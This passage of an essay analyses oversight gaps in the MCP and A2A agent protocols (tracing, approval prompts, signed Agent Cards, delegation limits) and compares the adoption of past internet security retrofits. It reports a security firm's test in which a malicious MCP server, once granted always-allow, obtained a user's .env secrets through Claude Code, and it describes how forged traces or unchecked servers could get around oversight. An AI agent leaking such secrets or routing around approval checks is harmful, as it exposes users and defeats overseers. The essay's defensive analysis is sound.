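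Dropping Logging was reasonable, because an auditor could not rely on messages that servers could omit and clients could discard. But MCP now does little for record-keeping beyond recommending that clients log tool use. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe contrasts this with progress on access control. Companies can now decide centrally which agents may use which systems, but many discover only during an incident that they can't tell what an agent did or who authorised it.

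### What a trace reveals

MCP does standardise the names of three tracing fields: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Several developers already used these names, and MCP adopted them so that nobody would add a prefix and break the connection between different programs' records.

The most important field is `traceparent`, which W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines. It contains an ID for the whole job, an ID for the caller's step, and a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded that step.

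Suppose an assistant asks the company's document store to delete three drafts. Before deleting them, the store's server calls a second MCP server, which belongs to a backup company, to copy the files. If everyone keeps records, the trace might look like this, with shortened IDs:

| Recorded by | Step | Job ID | Step ID | Caller's step | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Calls `delete_files` | 4bf9 | a1 | | 0.0–3.1 |
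| Document store | Runs `delete_files` | 4bf9 | b2 | a1 | 0.1–3.0 |
| Document store | Calls `copy_files` | 4bf9 | c3 | b2 | 0.2–1.9 |
| Backup company | Runs `copy_files` | 4bf9 | d4 | c3 | 0.3–1.8 |
| Document store | Erases the originals | 4bf9 | e5 | b2 | 2.0–2.9 |

An investigator with all five entries can see that the assistant started the job, that the store contacted a backup company the employee may never have heard of, and that the copying finished before the deletion began. The entries don't show whether the employee wanted the drafts deleted. The conversation might, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the messages given to a model opt-in. This protects private conversations but leaves less evidence about why a model chose a tool.

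The trace is not tamper-evident. Its fields have no signatures, and no hashes connect the entries as they do in a Certificate Transparency log. The backup company could delete its entry or write a false one, and the others would notice only if the change conflicted with their own records. The company could also put a new job ID on any further calls, which would separate them from the rest of the trace.

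Tracing isn't compulsory either. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sets rules for tracing fields that apply only when a request includes them. The official Ruby SDK passes these fields to the developer's code, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, but the developer has to connect them to a tracing tool. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* indicates that common names for other MCP data in trace records are still in development.

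Even companies that use tracing often record only a sample of requests, because recording everything can take too many resources under heavy load. If the assistant's operator, the document store and the backup company each independently kept a random one in 100, all three would keep the same job only once in a million. The flag in `traceparent` helps them coordinate, but W3C treats it as a recommendation. Sampling works well for finding a slow server, because the slowness recurs, but it can easily miss a single harmful deletion.

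Traces are also likely to break where one company's systems meet another's. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* advises services not to accept trace values from clients outside their trust boundary, because outsiders could use them to influence what the service records. The advice is sensible, but a backup company that follows it will start a new trace, and the investigator will have to match the two traces some other way. For A2A, Xiong and colleagues expect companies to need richer audit trails than the protocol currently guarantees.

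### How a server asks for approval

MCP recommends, but doesn't require, that the client get the user's approval for a tool call before sending it. A server can also send the user a question through the client, which MCP calls elicitation. In the deletion example, the document store might send the question "Delete 3 files?" and wait for the answer before deleting anything.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to make clear which server is asking and to offer clear ways to decline or cancel. There are two modes:

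- In form mode, the user answers inside the client and must be able to review and change the answers before the client sends them.
- In URL mode, the client shows the domain of a web page, asks for consent to open it, and leaves the user to deal with the server there. Servers must use this mode for passwords and payment credentials, so that the client and the model never see them.

The client reports the result as `accept`, `decline` or `cancel`, where `cancel` means that the user dismissed the question without choosing.

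Some server operators have their own reasons to use elicitation. Before July 2026, a server had to hold a connection open while it waited for an answer, which was difficult for Supabase, a database host whose server doesn't keep sessions. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Supabase's head of product welcomed the redesign that removed this requirement, because the company's tools can now ask users to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting. Supabase benefits from asking because a customer who loses a database by accident is likely to complain to the company.

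### Why approval depends on the client

The server can't tell whether a person approved the deletion. It receives the word `accept` from the client, and a client programmed to accept everything would send the same word. Some clients don't support elicitation, and the server must not send them questions, so the server's developer has to choose between refusing the deletion and carrying it out without approval. Servers can also suggest default answers, which clients should pre-fill, so a hurried user may approve a deletion by pressing one button.

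URL mode could make approval less dependent on the client. The document store could have the employee sign in on its own website and confirm the deletion there. The client couldn't fake that confirmation, although an agent with control of the employee's browser might still click the confirm button. This would be too much trouble for routine calls but might be worthwhile for deleting a database.

The client also decides how long an approval lasts. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by the security company Ox Security. A malicious MCP server asked for access to a harmless file, and the user granted it "always-allow" permission. The server then asked for sensitive files and got them without the user being asked again. These included `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys.

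According to Ox's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour after a user grants always-allow, and that the model's detection of malicious content is a best-effort heuristic, "not a security boundary". The reply is consistent with MCP, which leaves the design of approval to the client. The test used Haiku 3.5, an old, small model, and a current model might have refused to hand over the file. But users shouldn't rely on the model's judgement as a security boundary if Anthropic doesn't consider it one.

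Asking the user to approve every call wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent may make dozens of calls in one job and people tend to stop reading prompts when they see that many. A client could offer narrower permissions, such as always allowing access to one folder. This would have stopped Ox's attack if the sensitive files were outside that folder.

An employer can also take the decision away from the client. Wang (2026), in *The Human Gate*, describes a product from the software company TrueFoundry whose gateway holds any call that matches a rule and creates an approval request. A user's always-allow setting in the client wouldn't release a call held at the gateway. The employer still has to write the rules and can't simply rely on servers to label their dangerous tools, because under MCP, clients are supposed to distrust a server's descriptions of its tools' behaviour unless they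 trust the server.

Requiring approval can also discourage developers from supporting a feature. Sampling, which MCP deprecated together with Logging, lets a server request output from the client's model. To implement it properly, a client needs human approval, a way to choose the model, and several other safeguards. Model Context Protocol attributes the small number of clients that support sampling to this complexity, and recommends that servers call a model provider directly instead. Direct calls remove a route for attacks on the client, but the user can no longer review the requests.

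### Agent Cards and their signatures

The provider of an A2A agent may sign its Agent Card. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it.

The client still has to find out whose key signed the Agent Card. As with DKIM in email, a fraudster can write a card in another company's name and sign it with the fraudster's own key. The client therefore needs a list of keys it already trusts, or some other way to connect the key to the company. Xiong and colleagues consider how to validate Agent Cards at scale an open question.

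Relying on the domain name is also risky because domains can change owners. Ox examined 5,095 hostnames from three MCP registries and found that more than 2% no longer led anywhere. Some of the domains were for sale, so an attacker could buy one and impersonate the server that used to be there. The same could happen to an A2A agent whose provider let its domain lapse. A client that had saved the provider's old key could detect the change, but one that fetched the key from the domain each time would accept the new owner's key.

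### How authority gets lost in delegation

Even a genuine card identifies the agent's provider, not the person the agent is working for. Suppose an employee asks a planning agent to book a car to the airport for no more than $80. The planner delegates the booking to a travel company's agent through A2A, and that agent calls a taxi firm's MCP server:

| Request | Whom the login identifies | What the recipient knows about the limit |
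|---|---|---|
| Employee to planner | The employee | The employee stated it |
| Planner to travel company | The planner's operator | It is in the message, if the planner included it |
| Travel company to taxi firm | The travel company | Nothing, unless the travel agent mentions it |

If the travel agent books a $200 car, all the logins are valid and the taxi firm has no reason to object. The $80 limit was only a sentence in a message, which each agent had to understand, obey and pass on. An investigator would have to combine the records of three companies to find out where the limit was lost.

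MCP forbids servers from passing the employee's access token down the chain. If a server needs to use another company's service on the employee's behalf, the employee must authorise the server directly, for example on a web page that the client opens in URL mode. The server then stores the new credentials and must not give them to the client. This is safe, but somebody has to be available to approve each new connection, and permission to use a taxi account is not the same as permission to spend $80 on one trip.

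Another option is to send the employee's identity along with the trace. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, proposes using the `baggage` field to carry an identifier for the user who delegated authority. This could help a company follow a job through its own systems. It is much less reliable between companies, because the field is unsigned and any agent could insert somebody else's identifier. A receiving company that followed Splunk's advice would also ignore the field.

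### Five protocols and six governance functions

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with three other agent protocols as they stood in June 2026. It scores each protocol on six functions: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, human escalation, and audit. Each function earns two points if fully supported and one if partially supported, for a maximum of 12.

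| Protocol | Purpose | Membership | Deliberation | Audit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools | Absent | Absent | Partial | 1 |
| A2A | Delegating tasks | Partial | Absent | Absent | 1 |
| ACP | Negotiation between agents | Partial | Partial | Absent | 2 |
| ANP | Routing messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain | Partial | Absent | Partial | 2 |

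None of the five had any support for voting, preserving dissent or human escalation.

The scores are so low partly because Kang and Diponegoro designed the test for groups of agents that make decisions together. In their example, five agents decide whether a system's design meets compliance rules. One agent challenges a claim, all five vote in secret, and the minority's reasons stay on record. If the agents' average confidence is below 0.6, the decision goes to a human executive. These rules make sense for such a group, but a company with one agent that deletes drafts doesn't need voting or dissent.

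Kang and Diponegoro knew about elicitation in MCP but didn't count it as human escalation, because it doesn't send a group's decision to a human authority when confidence is low or risk is high. MCP would pass a looser test of whether a protocol can pause an action until a person answers. A2A probably would too, since a task can wait for input or authorisation. The table therefore doesn't show that agents using these protocols are unable to ask for approval. The strict test does identify a real omission, though, because neither protocol defines when an agent must ask or who has the authority to answer.

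The audit scores are less convincing. Full support would require tamper-evident logs that let someone reconstruct a decision. MCP received partial credit for its sessions and structured responses, while A2A received none for an optional extension that gives related messages a common tracing ID. A session seems no better as evidence than a tracing ID, and the July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, so part of the basis for its score is gone. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that awarding partial credit involves judgement. Their finding that ERC-8004 alone among the five had tamper-evident records is more solid. It gets those records from the blockchain it runs on.

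They estimated that the gaps could narrow significantly within 6 to 12 months, mainly through A2A extensions. The estimate relies heavily on one precedent, ERC-8004, which added reputation scores about six months after researchers pointed out that agent protocols lacked them. They also found that nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A, even though it had been possible for more than six months, which is a reason to expect slower progress.

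### Proposed additions

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents need shared systems outside the agents themselves, much as the web needs HTTPS. These systems would attribute actions to agents and the people responsible for them, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. The proposals include identity binding, which would connect an agent to a legally accountable person or company, and rollback, which would undo an agent's actions. An Agent Card partly provides identity binding, but neither MCP nor A2A has a general way to undo a completed action. The paper is a research agenda rather than a specification developers can implement.

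Proposals for finding agents through the Domain Name System (DNS) are more concrete. One, DNS-AID, gives each agent a domain name and requires DNSSEC, so that a client can verify that the agent's details came from that domain. In *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026) examined whether an agent's address, skills, protocol and certificate fingerprint would fit in a single DNS reply. They had little data on real agents, so they used the lengths of 119,757 web service addresses and the tool names in published MCP server code. They estimated that a fairly large entry would take 1,026 bytes, including the DNSSEC signature, while DNS operators recommend staying below 1,232 bytes to avoid splitting a reply. Most entries should therefore fit, but about one server in a hundred had tool names that alone exceeded 1,900 characters.

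All four researchers work at Verisign, which runs .com and would benefit if every agent needed a domain name. Their calculation shows that the idea is feasible, but not that anyone will adopt it. Most domain owners don't use DNSSEC, although a company setting up a new domain for its agents could sign it from the start. DNSSEC would make an agent's address harder to forge, but it wouldn't reveal whom the agent acts for. Someone who bought a lapsed domain could also sign its records.

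Michalak (2026) addresses the delegation problem in *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*. Under this proposal, a signed policy would state at the start of a job what the agent may do, such as spend up to $80 on a taxi. Each agent that passed the job on would add a signed receipt and could narrow the policy but not widen it. A separate program, outside the agent's control, would check each tool call against the policy and issue a receipt for its decision. If the program checked calls before they reached the taxi firm's server, it could reject the $200 booking.

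AgentROA only partly resembles routing authorisations. Its chain of receipts needs every agent in the chain to take part, so that part is closer to BGPsec, which almost no networks have deployed. The check in front of a tool is more promising, because a company could install it for its own agents without waiting for others. Michalak submitted AgentROA to the IETF as an individual, and no working group had adopted it when the draft expired in October 2026.

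## Why some retrofits spread and others stalled

Some of the older retrofits never reached wide use, and the others took from five to more than twenty years. The two efforts in agent protocols are too young to compare on that measure, but they can be compared on who bears the burden of adoption, who benefits from it and who could require it.

| What was added | Who pays | Who gains | Benefit to an early adopter | Gatekeeper | Years to wide use | Publishing against rejecting |
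|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing: signed records of who may announce an address block (RPKI) | Address holders, network operators | Address holders and people trying to reach them | Good for publishers, smaller for checkers | None | 12 | About 60% of routes have records; about a quarter of vantage points are behind checking |
| Domain names: signed answers (DNSSEC) | Domain owners, resolver operators | Domain owners and their visitors | Some protection, with a risk of outages | None | Not reached after 21 | 7% of domains signed; 36% of users behind checking |
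| Email: sender checks tied to the From line (DMARC) | Domain owners | Recipients, and owners whose names fraudsters use | Some protection, with a risk of losing genuine mail | Large mailbox providers | About 12 | About half of popular domains publish; about half of those enforce |
| Web: encryption (HTTPS) and public certificate logs | Site owners, certificate authorities | Visitors and site owners | Immediate for HTTPS, slight for logging | Browser makers | About 20 for HTTPS, 5 for logging | Nearly all page loads encrypted; major browsers reject unlogged certificates |
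| Telephones: wiretap access (CALEA) | Carriers, taxpayers | Police | None for carriers | None, but a law | About 12 on newer mobile switches; not reached on landlines | No publishing step |
| MCP: logins for remote servers | Server operators | Server operators and their users | Immediate | None for the whole protocol | Too early | About 60% of public remote servers require a credential |
| MCP and A2A: records, approval and identity | Developers of clients, servers and agents | Employers, users, investigators | Good within one company, slight between companies | None | Too early | Mostly optional; no counts |

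A retrofit is in wide use here once it covers about half of whatever it applies to. The time to wide use runs from an early workable specification. Counting from 2006, when the IETF began work on the problem RPKI addresses, would add six years to RPKI's time.

No single column in the table explains which retrofits spread. Routing had no gatekeeper, yet the share of routes with records is larger than the share of popular domains with DMARC. Most domain owners don't sign their domains, even though signing gives them some protection immediately.

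### Network effects and lock-in

A messaging app becomes more useful to each user as more people join, which economists call a network effect. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) used models of this effect to argue that profit-seeking firms may not make their products fully compatible even when doing so would benefit society.

*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that the advantages of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when firms are unsure about each other's preferences. They may all wait, even though all would rather switch. This doesn't happen if all firms have the same preferences and know it, because each can switch, confident that the others will follow.

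*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) describes a further problem with switching gradually. The first users to move bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. A rush to a new standard can also strand people who still depend on the old one. Operators of small mail servers are in a somewhat similar position as the large providers tighten their rules.

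The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists and employers had stayed with an inferior layout because each had invested in it and expected the other to keep using it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that rival layouts were better. In *Network Externality* (1994), they accept that network effects are common but see little evidence that these cause markets to fail, because property rights, private deals or governments can correct the problem. Spulber (2008), another critic of lock-in arguments, points to the European Commission's badly wrong prediction that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate its rivals.

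As this dispute shows, low adoption of any retrofit may mean that people are stuck with the existing protocol, or that the retrofit isn't worth adopting. Huston makes the second argument about DNSSEC.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, side more with the lock-in theory. They cite a finding that larger banks adopted cash machines sooner than smaller ones. This is good evidence of a network effect, but it doesn't show that the market failed. They argue more persuasively that deals between winners and losers are hard to arrange when the gains are spread over many users. Three carriers could agree to cover most of China's addresses within months, but nobody can negotiate with the owners of several hundred million domains.

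### The problem of the unsigned message

Unlike people who switch keyboard layouts, those who adopt a retrofit can usually keep using the old form too. For example, people whose resolvers don't check signatures can still reach a domain signed with DNSSEC. Lock-in is therefore a weak barrier to publishing the new form but a stronger one to rejecting the old form, because a party that rejects it loses contact with everyone who still uses it.

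Ozment and Schechter show why this makes authentication especially hard to start. Suppose Bob has begun checking signatures on his email and gets an unsigned message in Alice's name. Bob can't tell whether Alice signs all her mail, in which case the message is a forgery, or has never adopted signatures, in which case it may be genuine. He can accept unsigned mail and gain little from checking, or reject it and lose mail from everyone who doesn't sign.

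Bob needs a trustworthy way to find out whether Alice has adopted signatures. A ROA, a DS record and a published DMARC policy each provide one, so Bob can reject messages that fail verification if their sender has adopted signatures, and still accept messages from everyone else.

Signatures on A2A Agent Cards are optional, so an attacker who replaces a signed card with a false one can leave the signature off. The client can't detect the omission unless it has information from another source that this provider signs its cards.

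### A simple model of adoption

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Many similar parties each decide whether to enforce a retrofit, which means refusing whatever fails its checks or asking others to refuse it. A party that enforces loses 4. It gains 1 regardless of what the others do, plus 10*x*, where *x* is the share of others who enforce, so its net gain is 1 + 10*x* − 4.

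A party that enforces alone loses 3, but if every party enforces, each gains 7. Enforcing breaks even when 30% of parties do it, where the benefit of 4 equals the cost. Any party that enforces before then takes a net loss. Once adoption passes 30%, each new adopter makes enforcing more attractive to the next, so adoption sustains itself.

A subsidy of 2 halves the cost and lowers the break-even point to 10%. The sponsor could stop paying once adoption passed 30%, because the parties would then enforce without the subsidy.

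Now suppose there is a cheaper first step. A party can publish the data that others need for their checks, at a cost of 1. (The cost of enforcing, 4, already includes this.) Publishing has no direct benefit in the model, but a gatekeeper can reward it with access worth 5, such as delivery to its users' mailboxes. With almost nobody enforcing yet, the choices are worth:

| Gatekeeper's rule | Do nothing | Publish only | Enforce |
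|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Publishing wins access | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Only enforcing wins access | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Parties only publish if that is enough to win access, because enforcing as well would subtract 3 from their payoff and add only 1. They also enforce when access requires it, because a payoff of 2 is better than nothing.

The weaker rule still helps somewhat, because a party that has already published needs to spend only 3 more to enforce, which lowers the break-even adoption level from 30% to 20%. But the rule doesn't help adoption get from zero to 20%.

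### Why compliance stops at the minimum

Email is close to the second row of the table. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft required a DMARC record but accepted `p=none`, and many domain owners published that. Certificate Transparency is closer to the third row. Chrome did not accept partial compliance from certificate authorities, and showed a full-page warning for new certificates without enough timestamps.

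Google's acceptance of `p=none` was still sensible, because in practice enforcing costs some companies more than others. If it costs a company 8 instead of 4, the company would lose 2 by complying with the strict rule. It would give up access instead, and the gatekeeper's users would stop receiving the company's mail.

Laws can have the same weakness as a gatekeeper's rule. Under CALEA, carriers didn't have to modify old switches until the government paid. SIDN set more careful conditions for its DNSSEC discount, which gave registrars a reason to do more than publish some kind of signature.

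A gatekeeper can also begin with the weaker rule and announce a date for the stricter one. Farrell and Saloner found that announcing a product in advance can be critical to its adoption. An announced deadline could work similarly in the model. A party expects to lose 3 by enforcing if it thinks nobody else will, but to gain 7 if it thinks everybody will enforce by next year. However, parties have to believe the deadline will hold. The FCC postponed its CALEA deadlines several times, and carriers learned to ask for extensions.

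### Where the model fits badly

RPKI departs furthest from the model, in which parties publish records first and enforce later. Testart and colleagues note that almost all tier-1 networks, the largest ones, were rejecting invalid routes in 2024, when about half of address blocks still had no record. Many smaller networks hadn't published theirs.

One reason is that a ROA is worth more to an address holder when more network operators check it, and checking is worth more to operators when more addresses have ROAs. *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (Katz and Shapiro, 1994) discusses similar markets, in which people use compatible components together. Ozment and Schechter compare DNSSEC's two sides to video rental shops and people who own video recorders. The model also counts every party equally, but a tier-1 network that rejects invalid routes protects many networks that do nothing.

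Most address holders that start creating ROAs cover all their addresses. In early 2025, 49.3% of organisations that got addresses directly from a registry had created at least one ROA, and 44.9% had covered all their addresses, according to Gouda and colleagues. So about nine in ten of those that started had finished, compared with about half for DMARC. The comparison is a little unfair, because covering another address block repeats a step the organisation already knows, while enforcing DMARC is a new and riskier step.

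The main obstacle for address holders seems to be getting started. Testart and colleagues found lower RPKI adoption among small networks and organisations outside the internet business, such as universities and government bodies, whose staff have less time for it and may not know about it. Gouda and colleagues estimated that 47% of the IPv4 prefixes without a ROA could get one with minimal technical effort. Large networks were already checking routes against ROAs, so a lack of network effects can't explain why those prefixes had none.

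DNSSEC is also a poor fit, because its costs grow with adoption. Let *x* be the share of a domain's visitors whose resolvers check signatures, and suppose the owner's mistakes cost 8*x*, in addition to the usual cost of 4. The net gain becomes 2*x* − 3, which is negative even when every resolver checks, so there is no break-even point. If automation halved the cost of mistakes, the net gain would be 6*x* − 3, and the owner would benefit from signing once *x* exceeded 50%.

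Domain owners can't remove all of this risk by being careful. Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues (2017), in *An End-to-End View of DNSSEC Ecosystem Management*, point out that DNSSEC is secure only if each party does its part correctly. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (2013) describes how signing a domain could once cut off visitors whose resolvers were faulty, even when nobody at the domain had made a mistake.

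HTTPS hardly needed a network effect, and its main obstacle was the cost of certificates. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates on the web, compared with 40 million .com names. Visa and Mastercard already required online merchants to use HTTPS, but other sites had not followed. The requirement did little to make certificates cheaper for those sites, and the cost fell for everyone only later, with Let's Encrypt.

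Applying the model to CALEA would mean setting the benefit of compliance to zero, however many carriers complied. Each carrier's decision would then depend on whether the expected penalty exceeded the cost of complying, and the FBI never took a carrier to court.

Record-keeping is harder to spread when jobs cross company boundaries. Suppose a job passes through three other companies, and an investigator can reconstruct it only if all three keep records. If each does so independently with probability *x*, a company's net gain from keeping records is 1 + 10*x*³ − 4, and the break-even value of *x* rises from 30% to 67%. A subsidy of 2 lowers it only to 46%. MCP logins are much easier to spread, because a server operator who adds one keeps strangers out regardless of what other operators do.

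More elaborate models can simulate the choices of individual providers, as Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006) did in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*. There isn't yet enough data on costs or traffic for agent protocols to make such a simulation very useful.

### When those who pay don't gain

Low adoption can come from poor incentives, poor coordination or lock-in, and a remedy for one may not fix another. One way to distinguish an incentive problem from the other two is to ask whether the parties paying for the retrofit would still prefer to drop it if everybody had already adopted it.

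*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) reviewed earlier protocols for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's design. It found that protocols spread most easily when the people who have to deploy them also gain the most, and when early adopters gain something before the rest of the internet adopts them. One example is WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi, which spread widely even though it was badly designed. The owner of each wireless network could turn it on without asking anyone else.

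Thaler and Aboba also found that security has little effect on whether a protocol succeeds at first, partly because attackers aren't interested until it is popular. MCP's growth before it had login rules is consistent with this. Security flaws can be fixed later if the protocol is easy to extend, but Thaler and Aboba warn that a flawed protocol that is hard to extend tends to fail. They give the example of early online games that were popular at first but failed because they couldn't prevent cheating.

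A temporary subsidy doesn't solve a lasting incentive problem. Suppose enforcing costs 4 and yields only 3, even when everybody does it. A subsidy of 2 makes enforcing worthwhile, but only while it lasts. Enforcers need a permanent reason, such as a legal duty, continuing payments or access to a gatekeeper's users.

The reason to adopt a retrofit also has to be strong enough. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) reports that South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives for IPv6, the newer internet address system, and that Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it. Few of these measures were strong enough to drive much deployment.

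### When nobody wants to go first

If everyone would gain by moving together but the first to move would lose, the problem is coordination. A temporary subsidy can work, and so can an agreement among a large enough group. In the original model, if parties making up 40% of the total enforce together, each gains about 1, and outsiders then gain by joining them.

The companies behind World IPv6 Day used this approach in 2011. A website that turned on IPv6 could lose visitors whose equipment handled it badly, and those visitors might go to a competitor. Several competitors therefore turned it on for the same day, planning to turn it off afterwards. They found no serious problems, and some left it on. For World IPv6 Launch the following year, websites were asked to enable IPv6 permanently, and large internet providers were asked to enable it for at least 1% of their users. Thaler credits much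 of the launch's success to the Internet Society, a non-profit that got the competitors to move at the same time.

Another way to avoid the problem is to start where one organisation can get most of the benefit. SSH, a secure way to control another computer, spread this way because people mostly used it to reach their own employer's machines, so an administrator could switch a whole organisation at once. Ozment and Schechter contrast it with IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic generally. Companies adopted IPsec to connect their staff to the office, but this gave outsiders no reason to use it, so it spread little further.

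Agent records could spread or stall. A company can benefit immediately from tracing its own agents, but that won't necessarily lead its suppliers to keep compatible records.

Waiting can also be sensible when the technology is still changing. In their survey of lock-in research, Farrell and Klemperer discuss the option value of waiting as a source of inertia. MCP's maintainers have revised its login rules three times since introducing them, so a developer who waited avoided some rework. In this case, a stable specification might do more for adoption than a subsidy.

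### When the old form won't go away

Lock-in remains a problem after many parties have adopted a retrofit, because they still need to communicate with those who haven't. Making the new mechanism compatible with the old one helps adoption at first but can delay the end of the transition. Thaler warns that the longer two mechanisms coexist, the more the old one may spread. While both are in use, attackers can choose the weaker one or pretend not to understand the stronger one.

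One remedy is a flag day, when everyone drops the old form at once. This is impractical for most internet protocols, but it can work for a smaller change. Some older servers could not properly handle EDNS, which lets the domain name system carry new kinds of information. Resolvers turned EDNS off for those servers, so the servers' operators had little reason to fix them. In 2019 the makers and operators of resolvers removed this workaround on an agreed date. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, report that this took enormous coordination and left a small number of domains unreachable for most users.

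Retrofits can spread more easily through changes to default settings. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) lets network equipment signal congestion before it has to drop data. In the 2000s it made some home routers crash, and firewalls began to block it. Linux and Windows servers later began to accept ECN by default when another computer requested it, but didn't request it themselves. This carried almost no risk. Support among the million most popular websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014.

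Those servers supported ECN, but other computers still had to request it and network equipment had to send the warnings. Safer defaults in MCP's software development kits could similarly spread support for oversight without ensuring that anyone uses it.

Thomson and Pauly found that the parts of a protocol designed for future changes often stop working if nobody uses them. Developers may never notice that their software mishandles an unfamiliar value, and the longer that software stays in use, the harder it is to correct. Some web browsers and servers now deliberately send meaningless values from a reserved list so that these errors appear early. Intermediaries can also delay new features. In internet telephony, some intermediaries drop fields they don't recognise, so features that depend on those fields have to wait until operators update the intermediaries.

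An optional approval or audit field in MCP could fail in the same way if clients rarely sent it and gateways discarded it. Even if the field is introduced early, ordinary software has to use it regularly, or a later rule requiring it may break more systems than expected.

### Limits of the comparison

Seven cases are too few to separate the causes of adoption, especially where several causes coincided. HTTPS gained free certificates, browser warnings and browser features limited to HTTPS within a few years, and .nl domains had both a discount and government support. The cases also aren't independent. Google runs a large resolver and a large mailbox provider, makes the most popular browser and started A2A. Engineers also copy what worked, as the designers of ASPA did when they returned to the approach behind ROAs.

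The cases here favour retrofits that got far enough to be measured. A proposal that nobody deployed leaves no adoption figures and often no explanation of why it failed. A draft from the IRTF, a research group associated with the IETF, is meant to correct this bias by collecting lessons from networking techniques that mostly went undeployed. Of these cases, BGPsec comes closest to such a failure, and even it became a standard. A new oversight mechanism's chances of adoption are therefore probably worse than the table suggests.

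The engineers' advice has a similar bias. Thaler and Aboba say they included only enough case studies "to justify the conclusions", and Thaler's later memo uses the same wording. This is reasonable for practical guidance, but it means the cases illustrate the conclusions rather than test them.

Adoption is also easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Ozment and Schechter expected that government rules, software subsidies and related technologies would together be enough to spread DNSSEC widely among those who would benefit. Twenty years later, 7% of domains have it. They plainly hoped for more, but their forecast is hard to disprove because those who didn't adopt DNSSEC may not have stood to benefit.

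The designers of the stalled retrofits had identified sensible remedies, but they may have misjudged demand. IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures* argues that security protocols fail more often because their designers misunderstand the risks and what users need than for technical reasons. A model of adoption can't correct for this mistake, because the size of the benefit is one of its inputs.

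Of the older cases, only the telephone retrofit was built for an outside overseer, so it may be the most relevant to outside oversight of agents. Using all seven cases to judge how fast such oversight could spread would make it look easier to achieve than it is.

### Whether slow means failed

Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before deciding that an average protocol has failed. Almost seven years after the IETF published RPKI's core standards, coverage was still so low that a reviewer could easily have judged it a failure. ECN also recovered after its first deployment failed. MCP's login rules are less than two years old, so their low adoption is weak evidence of where they will end up. DNSSEC has had far longer, so its adoption is stronger evidence.

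A slow retrofit is harder to justify when use of the protocol is growing quickly. Monthly downloads of MCP's development kits increased more than sevenfold in the year to November 2026. If agents take on more valuable work at anything close to that rate, most of the possible harm could occur before a retrofit is finished, even on a schedule that would have been normal for routing.

A retrofit's adoption rate is also a poor measure of the protection it gives. RPKI checks by a few large networks protect many others, and most wiretaps didn't involve the landlines where CALEA did badly. For agents, it would be more useful to know what share of deletions or payments pass through a check than what share of servers have one.

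Partial deployment of an oversight check can prevent most accidents long before it does much to stop people who are trying to get around it. Suppose 90% of the servers that can delete data require a person's approval, and that these servers handle 90% of deletions. An agent that is about to delete the wrong files by mistake will usually need approval first, but someone who wants to avoid the check can choose a server from the other 10%.

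## Who could require oversight of agents, and what it would miss

Several companies and governments could impose oversight on part of the traffic over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), but none can yet impose it on every agent that uses them. Even together, they would miss much of what agents do outside these protocols.

| Who | What they control | What they could require | Why they might not |
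|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI applications | Which servers a popular client connects to | Logins, trace fields, accurate labels on dangerous tools | A rival with looser rules may offer more tools |
| Hosting platforms and gateway operators | The traffic that passes through them | Logins, logs and blocked calls | Developers can move elsewhere |
| Large tool providers | Access to their own data and services | Narrow permissions, approval on their own websites | They want the business that agents bring |
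| Enterprise buyers | Their own agents and their contracts with suppliers | Records, approvals, central control of access | They gain little from oversight by outsiders |
| Insurers | The price and terms of cover | Evidence that a customer has controls | They have little experience of losses caused by agents |
| Governments | The law and their own purchasing | Any of the above | They may not know yet which rules would work |

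### Makers of AI applications

A handful of companies make the best-known MCP clients. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* names ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and Visual Studio Code among the products that have adopted the protocol. If the makers of these products and Claude all refused to connect to servers that don't require a login, most server operators would have a strong reason to require one. Certificate authorities gave in to similar pressure from Chrome.

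Application makers could start by making oversight a condition of listing in their directories. Anthropic listed more than 950 servers in Claude's directory in July 2026, and millions of people use them every day. That is only about 1% of the servers AgentMarketIndex lists, but installs are concentrated on a few popular servers, so conditions for listing could affect a much larger share of use. Anthropic also gives the developers of listed servers a dashboard showing usage, errors and delays, so it has the kind of data that Chrome's developers used to time their warnings and that MCP's maintainers lack.

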